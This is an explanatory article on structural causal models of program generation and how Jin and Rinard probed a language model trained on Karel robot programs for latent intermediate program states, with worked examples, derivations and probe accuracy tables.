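# Structural causal models of program generation as ground truth for testing what language models represent

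## What is a structural causal model of program generation?

A structural causal model (SCM) of program generation is a formal description of how a computer produced a body of text made up of programs and their results. It lists every quantity the computer drew at random or calculated, including those it never printed, and the rule that produced each one. Researchers use SCMs to study language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn by predicting text. A researcher who knows the exact value of something the text leaves out can check whether a language model trained on that text has learned to represent it.

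Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT ran this check in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), using a model whose training text consisted only of short robot-control programs, each with the robot's surroundings before and after the run. In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), they described how that text was generated as an SCM and used causal analysis to interpret their measurements. In a separate use of the phrase, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana built an SCM in *CodeSCM* (2025) of how the parts of a prompt, such as instructions, existing code and input-output examples, affect whether a language model generates correct code.

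### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

An SCM consists of a set of variables, a graph of which variables directly cause which, and a function for each caused variable that computes its value from its direct causes. The functions are the model's mechanisms. The usual notation for a mechanism is

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents" in the graph) and U_i for any random influence from outside. The sign := marks an assignment. According to *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), it means that the parents and the noise determine X_i, which is a stronger claim than correlation. Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, illustrates the difference with a disease and its symptom. The severity of the symptom equals some multiple of the severity of the disease, plus other factors. As algebra, that equation works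 equally well in both directions. As an assignment it runs one way only, so a drug that suppresses the symptom does nothing to the disease.

Variables with no parents are exogenous, which means the SCM does not explain what causes them. A mechanism determines the value of every other variable, and these variables are called endogenous. A modeller who leaves out an arrow from one variable to another claims that the first has no direct influence on the second. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

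The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains all this with a gas grill. Its mechanisms are three multiplications:

- Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame := Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

The exogenous variables are the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 (high), the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat, also coded 3. In an acyclic model without noise, the exogenous values determine all the others, which can be calculated by working down the graph in order. If the exogenous values are random, drawing them first and then applying the assignments from the top down produces random samples of the whole system, as *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes.

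An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x by replacing X's mechanism with a constant and leaving every other mechanism alone. On the graph, this removes all the arrows that point into X. Suppose someone forces the flame of the grill down to 1 while the knob stays at 3. The meat comes out rare, because it depends on the flame, but the gas level is still 3. A cook who only observes a low flame on a lit grill can infer that the gas level is also low, but this inference fails when the flame has been forced down, because the flame no longer depends on the gas.

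The variables also differ in whether they are observed. Suppose a log of the evening records the four settings and the finished meat, but not the gas level or the flame. Those two are then latent variables, because they helped produce what the log contains but don't appear in it. A reader who has the three equations can still calculate both exactly from the log. Without the equations, a reader with many such logs would have to infer from regularities in them that something like a flame exists.

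### Language models, activations and probes

A language model trained on text is in the second reader's position. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word, for example), given the tokens so far. Training shows the model a large amount of text, without telling it what the text is about, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

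The model computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, at each layer between the input tokens and the output probabilities. If the model represents a latent variable, the representation must be in these activations, but the numbers are unlabeled, so a person cannot read it off directly. Jin and Rinard averaged the activations across their model's layers, which left 1,024 numbers for each token of a program.

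A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021) describes the general procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers feed an input x to a trained model f, record the activations f_l(x) at some layer l, and pair them with the value z of the property of interest for that input. They train a classifier g on many such pairs to predict z from f_l(x), then measure g's accuracy on pairs not used in training. The model f stays fixed throughout.

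The simplest probe is linear and scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of the activations. Jin and Rinard also used multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that can pick up more complicated patterns. High probe accuracy shows that a suitable classifier can recover z from the activations. Belinkov stresses that it does not show that the model uses z, because the model and the probe are trained separately.

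The procedure depends on z. If the labels are wrong or disputed, the accuracy is hard to interpret, so it helps to work with text whose hidden variables have values a computer can calculate.

### Karel: a small language with an exact meaning

Karel is a teaching language from Stanford in which beginners steer a robot around a grid. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, later adopted it as a standard test, where a system is given pairs of grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Jin and Rinard kept the task but reduced the language to five actions. Their grid is 8 by 8, and each cell contains the robot, markers, an obstacle or nothing.

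| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| move | The robot advances one cell in the direction it faces, or stays put if an obstacle is in the way |
| turnLeft | The robot turns 90 degrees to the left |
| turnRight | The robot turns 90 degrees to the right |
| putMarker | The robot adds a marker to its cell, unless there are already ten |
| pickMarker | The robot removes a marker from its cell, if there is one |

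The full language also has loops and conditional statements, but Jin and Rinard removed both. The remaining programs are straight-line programs, in which the computer carries out each action once, in order. This makes the causal graph simple, because a program of seven actions always takes seven steps. With a loop such as "keep moving until you meet an obstacle", the number of steps would depend on the grid, so no single graph would fit every run of the same program.

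The program state is the full condition of the grid world at one moment, meaning where everything is and which way the robot faces. The semantics of the language defines what each action does to the state. Jin and Rinard use one form, small-step semantics, which describes a run as a series of single steps. Each step takes the current state and one action and returns the next state. In this version of Karel, every action yields exactly one new state, so a program with n actions passes through n + 1 states, written s_0, s_1, ..., s_n. This sequence is called a trace, and the formal meaning of a program is the collection of all its traces, one for each possible starting grid.

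A trace records a program's intermediate states as well as its input and output. If a robot starts facing east, the program `turnLeft, turnRight` leaves it facing east, and so does `turnRight, turnLeft`. The first and last grids are the same for both programs, but halfway through, the robot faces north in the first program and south in the second.

A full program state is an awkward thing to predict, since it covers 64 cells, most of which stay the same from one step to the next. Jin and Rinard therefore reduce each state to three features: the robot's position, the direction it faces, and whether there is an obstacle directly ahead. The technique behind this step is abstract interpretation, in which one replaces exact values by coarser ones and still draws only sound conclusions about the program. Their example is multiplication. Forget the size of every integer and keep only its sign, and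 it is still possible to say that a negative times a negative is positive. (Addition is less obliging, because the sign of a positive plus a negative depends on the sizes.)

In Karel, the action and the three features before a step determine the robot's position and direction after it. If the robot moves or turns, the new obstacle feature also depends on what the grid contains in front of the robot. Putting down or picking up a marker changes none of the three features. The researchers' program executes each action on the full grid, so it has all three features for every state.

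### The SCM of the corpus

The corpus, which runs to half a million programs, comes from a short generating procedure. The computer picks a length n between 6 and 10 and draws n actions at random. It draws a starting grid, also at random, runs the program on it and keeps the result. Then it prints the starting grid, the final grid and the list of actions, in that order, with each grid spelled out row by row at one token per cell. As an SCM, the procedure comes down to a single mechanism that repeats:

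s_i := f(s_{i-1}, p_i), for i = 1, ..., n

Here p_i is the i-th action and f is the semantics of Karel. The exogenous variables are the starting grid s_0 and the actions p_1 to p_n. The text includes all of these and the final state s_n. The intermediate states, s_1 to s_{n-1}, are latent, and the researchers look for these in the model's activations.

In many sciences, the hidden variables of an SCM are the exogenous ones. Pearl mentions genetic factors and socioeconomic conditions, which nobody can measure precisely. In the Karel corpus, the exogenous variables all appear in the text, and the hidden variables are the ones in the middle of the graph. Because f is deterministic, all the randomness comes from the starting grid and the choice of actions. Anyone who knows those and f can compute every hidden variable.

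No arrow leads from s_0 directly to s_2, because the starting grid affects s_2 only through s_1. There is also no arrow from a state to the next action, because the sampling program ignores the state when it draws actions. A human programmer who sees a wall ahead of the robot will write a turn, but the sampling program may well send the robot into the wall three times in a row. The final grid appears in the text before the actions that produce it, so the order of the text differs from the causal order.

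In the version of the corpus that Jin and Rinard built for the *Emergent Representations* experiments, each program comes with five starting grids and five final grids. The full graph therefore has five separate chains of states, and the same actions are causes in all five. *Latent Causal Probing* draws only one chain, but the same reasoning applies to each. Also, the robot's token hides the markers in the cell where the robot stands, so even the printed grids omit the number of markers there. That number never affects where the robot goes or which way it faces.

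### An example with three actions

Cells are labelled (column, row), and row numbers increase to the north, so (2,3) is directly north of (2,2). A robot stands at (2,2) facing east, and the only obstacle on the grid is at (3,3). The program is turnLeft, move, turnRight, which is shorter than the programs in the corpus but works the same way.

| State | Reached by | Position | Facing | Obstacle ahead | Shown in the text |
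|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | start | (2,2) | east | no | yes |
| s_1 | turnLeft | (2,2) | north | no | no (latent) |
| s_2 | move | (2,3) | north | no | no (latent) |
| s_3 | turnRight | (2,3) | east | yes | yes |

Excluding separators, the text for this example contains 131 tokens: 64 for the starting grid, 64 for the final grid and three for the actions. None of them records that the robot ever faced north. But the researcher ran the program and kept the trace, which shows that the robot faced north after the first action, so a probe for its direction at that point can be checked against the correct answer.

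The latent values depend on both the grid and the program. If the obstacle were at (2,3) instead, the same move would leave the robot where it was, and s_2 would equal s_1.

An intervention on a latent state works as it did for the flame of the grill. With the obstacle back at (3,3), suppose do(s_1) places the robot at (2,2) facing east, as though the first turn had never taken effect. The starting grid and the list of actions, including turnLeft, stay the same. The mechanism then continues from s_1, so move takes the robot to (3,2) and turnRight leaves it facing south. The final state is now (3,2) facing south instead of (2,3) facing east. This intervention takes a few lines of code in a synthetic corpus, but it can't be performed on the finished texts of a real one.

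### Why programs suit the purpose

Most work with probes has dealt with natural language, where people supply the labels. To test whether a model represents parts of speech, a researcher needs text in which someone has marked every noun and verb. Annotators follow guidelines based on a theory of grammar, and another theory might classify some words differently. Belinkov points out that the need for annotations restricts researchers to existing datasets, which are often in English and cover only certain properties. A deeper difficulty is that, even if all annotators agree, it is unclear whether the category "noun" played any part in producing the sentence or is only a convenient way to sort words afterwards.

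With Karel, the labels come from an interpreter, the program that executes other programs. This labelling is cheap and requires no judgement calls. Jin and Rinard used half a million labelled samples for the probes in *Latent Causal Probing*, which would have been expensive to label by hand. The labels also refer to states that took part in producing the text, since the computer had to pass through s_1 to reach s_2.

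Jin and Rinard's causal model is more secure than most because they wrote the software that generated their corpus, and their SCM restates that software. Pearl warns that in a typical study with structural equations, the data can test only a tiny portion of the assumptions, and the rest must rely on scientific judgement. A researcher who models the effect of schooling on income, for example, has to justify every arrow left out of the causal graph.

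Researchers can also change the rules. If they redefine turnRight so that the robot turns left and run the generator again, they get the corpus that would have existed under the new rules. Jin and Rinard consider the equivalent for parts of speech, asking what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. It is hard to say what that question means, so a method that needs to compare the actual text with such an alternative can't be used for parts of speech.

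Belinkov points out that researchers have to decide in advance which property to probe for, and this restriction applies to programs as much as to prose. The interpreter supplies the exact position, direction and obstacle for every step. But a model might track the grid in other terms, such as the robot's remaining distance from its final position, and a probe for compass direction could miss that entirely.

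## Why would a next-token predictor need the intermediate program states?

Training rewards only next-token prediction, so it encourages a language model to represent the intermediate states of a Karel program only if those states make the next token easier to predict.

Jin and Rinard note that if the robot in s_{n-1} is one cell short of its place in the final grid, the last action is probably move, so a model trained to predict p_n might come to represent s_{n-1}. The derivation below, which is not theirs, extends this remark from the last action to every action in the program.

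### From the causal graph to the next action

Actions are drawn at random without regard to the grids, so each has a prior probability of one in five at every step. They become predictable because the text gives the final grid before the program. Similarly, two dice rolls are independent, but if we know they add up to seven, a three on the first die means a four on the second. Knowing the final grid makes a program's actions depend on each other in the same way.

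Suppose first that every program has exactly n actions. All sequences of n actions are equally likely until the final grid rules out those that end in the wrong state, and the survivors remain equally likely. Write C_k(s, g) for the number of sequences of k actions that lead from state s to state g. After i − 1 actions the program has reached s_{i-1}. The chance that the next action is a equals the share of surviving completions that begin with a:

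P(p_i = a | s_0, s_n, p_1, ..., p_{i-1}) = C_{n-i}(f(s_{i-1}, a), s_n) / C_{n-i+1}(s_{i-1}, s_n)

The right side of this equation depends on the starting grid and the earlier actions only through s_{i-1}. Given s_{i-1}, s_n and the number of actions so far, the next action is therefore independent of s_0 and the earlier actions. The same is true of the entire rest of the program, since every surviving completion has the same probability, 1 / C_{n-i+1}(s_{i-1}, s_n).

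The causal graph gives the same result without counting. Every path from s_0 or an earlier action to p_i passes through s_{i-1}, and fixing s_{i-1} blocks all of them.

Programs in the corpus have between six and ten actions, and the text doesn't indicate the length in advance. The predictor therefore has to add up the counts for every length that is still possible, weighting each completion five times as heavily as one that is one action longer. The possible lengths depend only on how many actions have already appeared, so the conclusion still holds.

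Given the final grid and the step count, the current state is a sufficient summary of the past in the statistical sense, meaning that the full past would add nothing to a prediction of the future. The state helps to predict actions only because the final grid comes before the program in the text. If the grid came after the program, the model would need the robot's position only when it reached the grid.

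### A robot on a line

In a smaller world, a robot on a line takes four steps, each left or right with equal probability, and gets from 0 to +2. It must have taken three steps right and one left, so there are four possible programs, all equally likely.

| Steps so far | Position | Chance that the next step is right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3/4 |
| left | −1 | 1 |
| right | +1 | 2/3 |
| left-right or right-left | 0 | 1 |
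| right-right | +2 | 1/2 |
| any order of two rights and one left | +1 | 1 |
| right-right-right | +3 | 0 |

After left-right or right-left, the robot is back at 0 with two steps remaining, and both must be to the right, whichever way it went first. After right-right, it is already at +2, so it can step in either direction but must then step back.

The chance of a step to the right also depends on the step count. At position 0, it is 3/4 at the start but 1 after two steps.

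Tracking the position reduces prediction loss, measured here in bits, where predicting a fair coin flip has a loss of one bit. If a predictor uses both endpoints but not the steps taken so far, the best it can do is give "right" a probability of 3/4 at every step, for an average loss of 3.25 bits per program. Tracking the position and the step count reduces the loss to 2 bits, the amount needed to identify one program out of four. Next-token training rewards this reduction, even though positions never appear in the tokens.

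### Five grids at once

The *Emergent Representations* corpus has five pairs of grids per program, so a completion remains possible only if it takes each of the five current states to its own final grid. The sufficient summary therefore consists of the five current states, the five final grids and the step count.

Adding a second robot to the line shows why one state is no longer enough. It follows the same program as the first but starts at +1, and a wall stops it from going beyond +2. After right-right, the first robot is at +2 and its next step could be left or right. The second robot is also at +2, because the wall blocked its second step. If it must finish at +2, the remaining steps are left-right. If it must finish at +1, they are right-left, because the wall blocks the step to the right. The second robot's current and final positions therefore determine the order of the remaining steps,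 which the first robot's positions left open.

### Summaries smaller than the state

A sufficient summary need not be the smallest one. The starting grid and the full list of actions are also sufficient, but the list grows with each step. The program state can also contain more than prediction requires. On the open line, suppose k steps remain and the goal is d cells to the right. The chance that the next step is to the right is (k + d) / 2k, whatever the robot's position. A robot going from 50 to 52 has the same chance of stepping right as one going from 0 to +2 with the same number of steps left.

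Karel also has states that a predictor can merge without loss. Suppose two states differ only in the number of markers under the robot, and the final grid shows the robot in that same cell. The robot's token hides the markers there, so both states allow the same completions with the same probabilities.

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, describes the result of all such mergers. It groups two histories together whenever they lead to the same distribution over futures. The groups are called causal states, though the name has nothing to do with interventions. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that these groups are the smallest summary that still allows accurate prediction. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, every other summary that predicts equally well only subdivides them. For example, the full action list separates left-right from right-left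 although the two have the same future.

If a model kept only the smallest summary, a probe for the full state would fail on the distinctions that prediction doesn't need, and this would be no defect in the model. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, ran a test that bears on this possibility. The task takes four numbers a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15, and computes

- z_2 = (a + b + c) mod 16
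- z_3 = (5 × z_2 + d) mod 16
- answer = z_3 mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Adding 8 to z_2 changes z_3 but never the answer. With the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, for instance, z_2 is 4, z_3 is 5 and the answer is 5. Replacing z_2 by 12 makes z_3 equal to 13, and the answer is still 5. Only z_2 mod 8 matters.

Belay trained three small models on the answers alone, and all three answered every held-out question correctly. It then used linear probes to look for z_2 in one of the models, at 20 combinations of layer and token position.

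| What the probe had to predict | Best accuracy | Chance | Accuracy required in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_2 (16 values) | 23.80% | 6.25% | 70% |
| z_2 mod 8, the part the answer needs | 45.54% | 12.5% | 90% |
| which of two values with the same answer | 50.39% | 50% | 75% |

The probes found no sign that the model distinguishes between values of z_2 with the same remainder mod 8, a distinction the answer doesn't require. Their accuracy on the full value was close to the 23% expected from reading z_2 mod 8 with 45.54% accuracy and guessing the rest. This is consistent with a model that keeps only the information it needs for the answer. But accuracy on z_2 mod 8 was itself far below the threshold, so Belay did not establish that the model computes it as a separate step. The model may add all the inputs in some other way, or represent the value in a form that a linear probe misses. Belay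 calls the result a bounded negative because it covers one model, one type of probe and 20 locations.

Tracking intermediate values is more useful in the Karel task than in Belay's. Belay's models produced a single answer, whereas a Karel model has to predict six to ten actions in a row, and the current state can affect each prediction.

### Looking back instead of summarising

A sufficient summary is all a predictor needs, but a model with spare capacity may keep the whole action history. Jin and Rinard's model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which makes the history easy to keep. At each token, a mechanism called attention gives a transformer access to what it computed at all earlier tokens. A recurrent network, an older design, has to pass everything it will need later through one vector of fixed size.

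*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token training alone does not guarantee that the activations at any one token summarise the past, because attention can look up past tokens whenever they become useful. The activations that produce the probabilities for the next action must contain whatever determines those probabilities. They don't yet need to contain details that matter only three actions later, because a transformer can work those out from the starting grid and the action list when they are needed.

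Teoh and colleagues' remedy is an extra training objective. A small second network predicts the model's final-layer activations at the next token, using only the current activations and that token. They prove that if a model meets both this objective and the standard one perfectly, its activations must form a sufficient summary of the past. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same objective for the same reason. Jin and Rinard trained with the standard objective, so the derivation from the causal graph gives a reason to look for the program state in their model's activations but doesn't guarantee that it is there.

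### When the text leaves a latent variable uncertain

The starting grid and the actions so far determine the robot's position and direction, but not the number of markers hidden under the robot at the start, which a predictor can only infer from what happens later. For an uncertain value like this, the ideal predictor holds a probability distribution over the possible values, called a belief state. When the text determines a value, the belief state puts all the probability on that value.

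*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates belief states with a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1, then a random bit. A reader who joins in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next, so each starts with a probability of one third. If the reader sees 0 and then 1, these must be the two fixed digits, so the next bit is random. If the reader sees 1 and then 0, it is equally likely that the 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or that the 1 was the random bit and another 1 follows.

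The next digit is a 50–50 guess in both cases, but the beliefs differ, and so do the probabilities of later digits. After 0, 1 and a random bit, the following digit is certain to be 0, whereas after 1, 0 and 1, it is random. A predictor that discarded this difference because it did not affect the next token would do worse one token later, unless it could reconstruct the difference.

The general rule for updating a belief is

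η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1)

η is a row of probabilities, one for each latent state of the source. The matrix T^(x) contains each probability of moving from one latent state to another while printing the token x. The final 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from sources of this kind and used linear regression to predict the ideal beliefs from the activations. For a source with three latent states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered its shape. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression no longer recovered the shape.

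They also tested a source that prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore kept distinctions that predicting the next token did not require. However, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

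*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) reports less favourable results from a different test. The researchers adapted models trained on sequences, including moves in the board game Othello, to small datasets in which each board position had a random label of 0 or 1. A model that organises its inputs by board position should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The models did this only weakly. They tended to group boards by their legal next moves, even though boards with the same legal moves can lead to very different games.

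The two findings may be compatible. Vafa and colleagues measured how models generalise to a new task, while Shai and colleagues looked for information anywhere in the activations. Information spread over several layers may have little influence on what a model learns next.

### Several latent variables in one model

A source can have several latent variables at once, as the five Karel chains do. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional latent space. Each token encoded the outputs of all five, but nothing in the text showed that the tokens had parts. Representing every combination of latent states would take 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas representing the five sources separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in total.

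After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The result was similar in a larger model with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint version. A model therefore doesn't always use its spare capacity, although the remaining 5% of the variation could contain other information about the past.

The preference for separate representations persisted even when it hurt prediction. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, beliefs about the five sources became correlated, and separate representations could no longer capture all the information useful for prediction. The models still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later used more dimensions under heavy noise, but kept to about ten throughout training under light noise. A trained model may therefore hold a summary that is not sufficient for optimal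 prediction. In Karel, the text determines the robot's position and direction in all five chains, so representing these separately would lose no information.

### What a latent variable is worth to a predictor

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a model gains from inferring one latent variable, T. In its toy world, each statement gives an attribute of a subject, such as the capital of a country, and each subject has one correct attribute. Every training example has two statements, and T governs both. With probability ρ, T equals 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, T equals 0 and both are random picks from a list of possible attributes.

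A wrong attribute in the first statement proves that T is 0. A correct one makes T = 1 very likely but not certain, since a random pick is sometimes right. A model that has memorised the facts can use this to predict the second attribute. It should assign high probability to the correct attribute if T is 1, and equal probability to every attribute on the list if T is 0.

For a long list of attributes, perfect knowledge of T reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

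H_2(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is greatest, at one bit, when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99 it is only 0.08 bits, because a model that always assumes T = 1 is rarely wrong.

Even this small benefit was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to distinguish true from false examples. At ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false first statement. This order makes sense because a model can't recognise a false statement before it knows the fact. Similarly, a model trained on Karel has to learn something about what the actions do before it can work out where they lead.

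Higher values of ρ delayed the encoding of T. The encoding still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where T never varies and encoding it does not improve prediction. But in a simplified version with fixed attention, true and false statements became separable even at ρ = 1. Such a representation can therefore also arise as a by-product of memorising facts, even when it does not improve prediction during training.

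## What was found in a model trained on Karel programs?

The experiment has two versions. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard used short programs and probed for one feature, the direction the robot faces. For the 2024 paper, they built a new corpus of longer programs and probed for three features.

The longer programs matter because a program with one action has no intermediate state. Programs in the 2023 corpus had one to eight actions, and half had only one. The trained model wrote even shorter programs than those in the corpus, averaging 1.6 actions, so about five in eight of the states in its traces were final states. The prompt already contained these final states whenever the program was correct. Programs in the 2024 corpus have at least six actions, so most of the states they pass through are latent.

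### The corpus and the model

*Latent Causal Probing* gives the size of the 2024 corpus as one million programs, but the half million given in *Emergent Representations* fits the token counts better. Training covered about 2.5 billion tokens in nearly six passes, or roughly 420 million tokens per pass. With a million programs, that would average 420 tokens per program, but the ten grids that come with each program already take 640 tokens.

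The model has 350 million parameters and uses the CodeGen architecture, a transformer design for writing code. Jin and Rinard trained it from random parameters and gave grid cells and actions their own tokens, so it could not draw on English or on other programming languages. Training took about eight days on one graphics processor.

To test the model, the researchers gave it five new pairs of starting and final grids and had it write a program using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They counted a program as correct if it turned all five starting grids into their final grids, even if it differed from the reference program that had generated the grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct. The 2023 model reached 96.4% on its easier task, ranging from 100% for reference programs with one action to 85.6% for those with eight.

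### What the model wrote during training

Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases. In the first, babbling, the output is repetitive and mostly unintelligible. In the second, syntax acquisition, the output looks like genuine solutions but usually doesn't work. In the third, semantics acquisition, correct programs become common. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares this sequence to a child learning to speak. The phase names describe the model's output, so showing that its activations change in a corresponding way requires separate evidence.

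The 2023 model also improved at predicting the final grids, a task the researchers had not set. During training it has to predict these grids as well as the program. The first is almost impossible to predict because the program comes later in the text, but each pair of grids narrows down what the program could be. Jin and Rinard found that the model predicted each successive final grid better than the one before, which suggests that it infers something about the program from the earlier pairs.

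Both models wrote programs that were shorter on average than the reference programs. In 2023, Jin and Rinard took this as evidence that a language model does more than repeat the statistics of its training text, since reliably finding a shorter equivalent program seems to require some understanding of what the actions do. The 2023 model never wrote a program of three actions. When three would have been enough, it added a putMarker, which at the end of a program changes only the cell hidden under the robot.

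The model's shorter programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a perfect predictor of the training text would also write short programs under greedy decoding. Suppose the robot has reached its goal in all five grids after six actions. The program may end there or continue for up to four more actions, but most further actions would move or turn the robot away from the goal. Counting the possible continuations, as in the derivation from the causal graph, shows that stopping is nearly three times as probable as any single further action. Greedy decoding therefore stops, while the random generator often added actions that cancelled out. But the predictor has to detect that the robot has reached the goal to stop at the right moment, so short programs are still some evidence that the model tracks the program state.

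### Pairing activations with program states

The researchers collected the data for the probes while the model was writing. At each step they recorded the activations, averaged them over the layers, let the model choose its next action and executed that action on the grid. In the notation of the causal model,

- h_i = the averaged activations after the model has read the grids and p_1, ..., p_{i-1}
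- p_i = the most probable next action, according to the model

The probe must predict features of s_i, the state after p_i, from h_i. Jin and Rinard call s_i the current state, which can be misleading because s_i results from an action the model has not yet received as input. For example, in the program turnLeft, move, turnRight, when the model has received turnLeft and is about to generate move, the "current" state is the one after the move. To predict it, a probe needs information about both the state so far and the next action.

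The activations must already contain information about the action the model will generate next. If that action were drawn at random, no probe could reliably predict its result.

Jin and Rinard repeated this procedure at regular intervals during training, each time fitting new probes on 100,000 traces. They tested each probe on traces from separate prompts. The traces include those of programs that fail to reach the final grids, because the interpreter can also execute incorrect programs.

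### How accurately can a probe read the current state?

Jin and Rinard combine a probe's accuracies on the three features into one number, which they call semantic content:

semantic content = (position accuracy × direction accuracy × obstacle accuracy)^(1/3)

This is the geometric mean, which falls more sharply than an ordinary average when one feature is much less accurate than the others. With accuracies of 90%, 90% and 30%, the ordinary average is 70% but the geometric mean is 62%.

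For the fully trained model, the semantic content of the current state was 63.2% when measured with a linear probe, 79.1% with a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer, and 82.3% with two hidden layers. The accuracies for states reached after six actions show the source of these differences.

| Feature | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 59.9% | 82.1% | 87.6% |
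| Position | 60.9% | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Obstacle ahead | 74.6% | 79.9% | 80.5% |

Random guessing would get the robot's direction right 25% of the time, since there are four directions, and its position almost never, so all three probes recover a good deal of information about both. The obstacle figures are harder to judge because a probe that always answers "no obstacle" would score well if most robots have a clear path ahead. The most powerful probe improves on the linear one by only six percentage points.

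The type of probe affects accuracy most for the robot's direction. The model may encode direction in a form that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, can't separate. Or the activations may contain a list of the turns so far, which the larger probes add up. Four left turns bring the robot back to its original direction, so the sum has to wrap around. A small neural network can learn to do this, but a linear probe can't. The accuracies alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Jin and Rinard used alternative semantics, which relabel the same programs under different rules for the actions, to separate the model's contribution from the probe's.

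Averaging over layers avoids having to choose one, but it may also have weakened these results, because it can blur information that is clear in only one layer. A probe of the best single layer might therefore do better.

### The same model without the final grids

Jin and Rinard also ran a test that separates reading a program from planning one. They replaced every final grid in the prompt with an empty grid and had the model read the reference program instead of writing its own. Nothing in this prompt indicates the next action, but the starting grids and the actions so far still determine where the robot is.

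| State | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last action the model has read | 57.7% | 77.3% | 81.6% |
| After the last action it has read | 60.5% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| After the next action ("current") | 54.6% | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| One action later | 52.4% | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| Two actions later | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.9% |

With two hidden layers, semantic content drops by almost 19 points between the last action the model has read and the next one. The next action is chosen at random, so semantic content should drop there if the activations track the program up to that point. The text is also unlike anything in training, where no program is paired with empty final grids, so the model can follow the program without seeing the correct final grids.

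When the model writes its own program from a normal prompt, the two-layer probe reaches 82.3% for the current state, about the same as for the last state read in this test. When the model chooses the action itself, it makes little difference that the action is still to come. But the tests differ in both the final grids and the source of the program. A third experiment changes only the source, using a normal prompt but making the model follow the reference program instead of its own choices. By the end of training, semantic content was lower in this condition than with the model's own programs, especially for current and future states. The activations thus fit what the model is about to write better than what the random generator wrote.

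### Does the model represent future states?

Jin and Rinard also make the stronger claim that the activations encode future states. They tested this by training probes to predict the state one or two actions after the current one. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the prompt determines the model's whole program and therefore every future state.

High accuracy on future states is not enough to support the claim, because many actions leave most of the probed features unchanged. A predictor given only the exact current state can therefore do well by choosing the most common outcome. This baseline scores 83.9% one action ahead and 75.6% two actions ahead. Of the three types of probe, only the one with two hidden layers beats it, and only at two actions ahead, where it scores 77.3%.

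A margin of 1.7 points in one comparison out of six is weak support, but the baseline is unusually strict. It starts from the true current state, whereas the probe works from activations that yield the current state with a semantic content of only 82.3%. If a probe could only read the current state with that accuracy and then make the baseline's guess, and every error about the present led to an error about the future, it would score about 0.823 × 0.756, or 62%, two actions ahead. The actual score of 77.3% is well above this rough estimate, although such a probe would score somewhat higher than 62% because some wrong readings of the present would still give correct predictions by luck.

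The 2023 version deals with this problem by including only cases where a probe gets the current direction right. Three of the five actions leave the direction unchanged, so with random programs the best guess is that the next direction will be the same, which is right 60% of the time.

| Predicting direction | Best guess from the true current direction | Probe, where it is right about the current direction |
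|---|---|---|
| One action ahead | 62.2% | 68.4% |
| Two actions ahead | 40.7% | 61.0% |

The 20-point difference at two actions ahead is much larger than any difference in the 2024 comparison. However, the cases where the probe correctly identifies the current state may be the easier ones, such as programs with few turns, where future states are probably easier to predict too.

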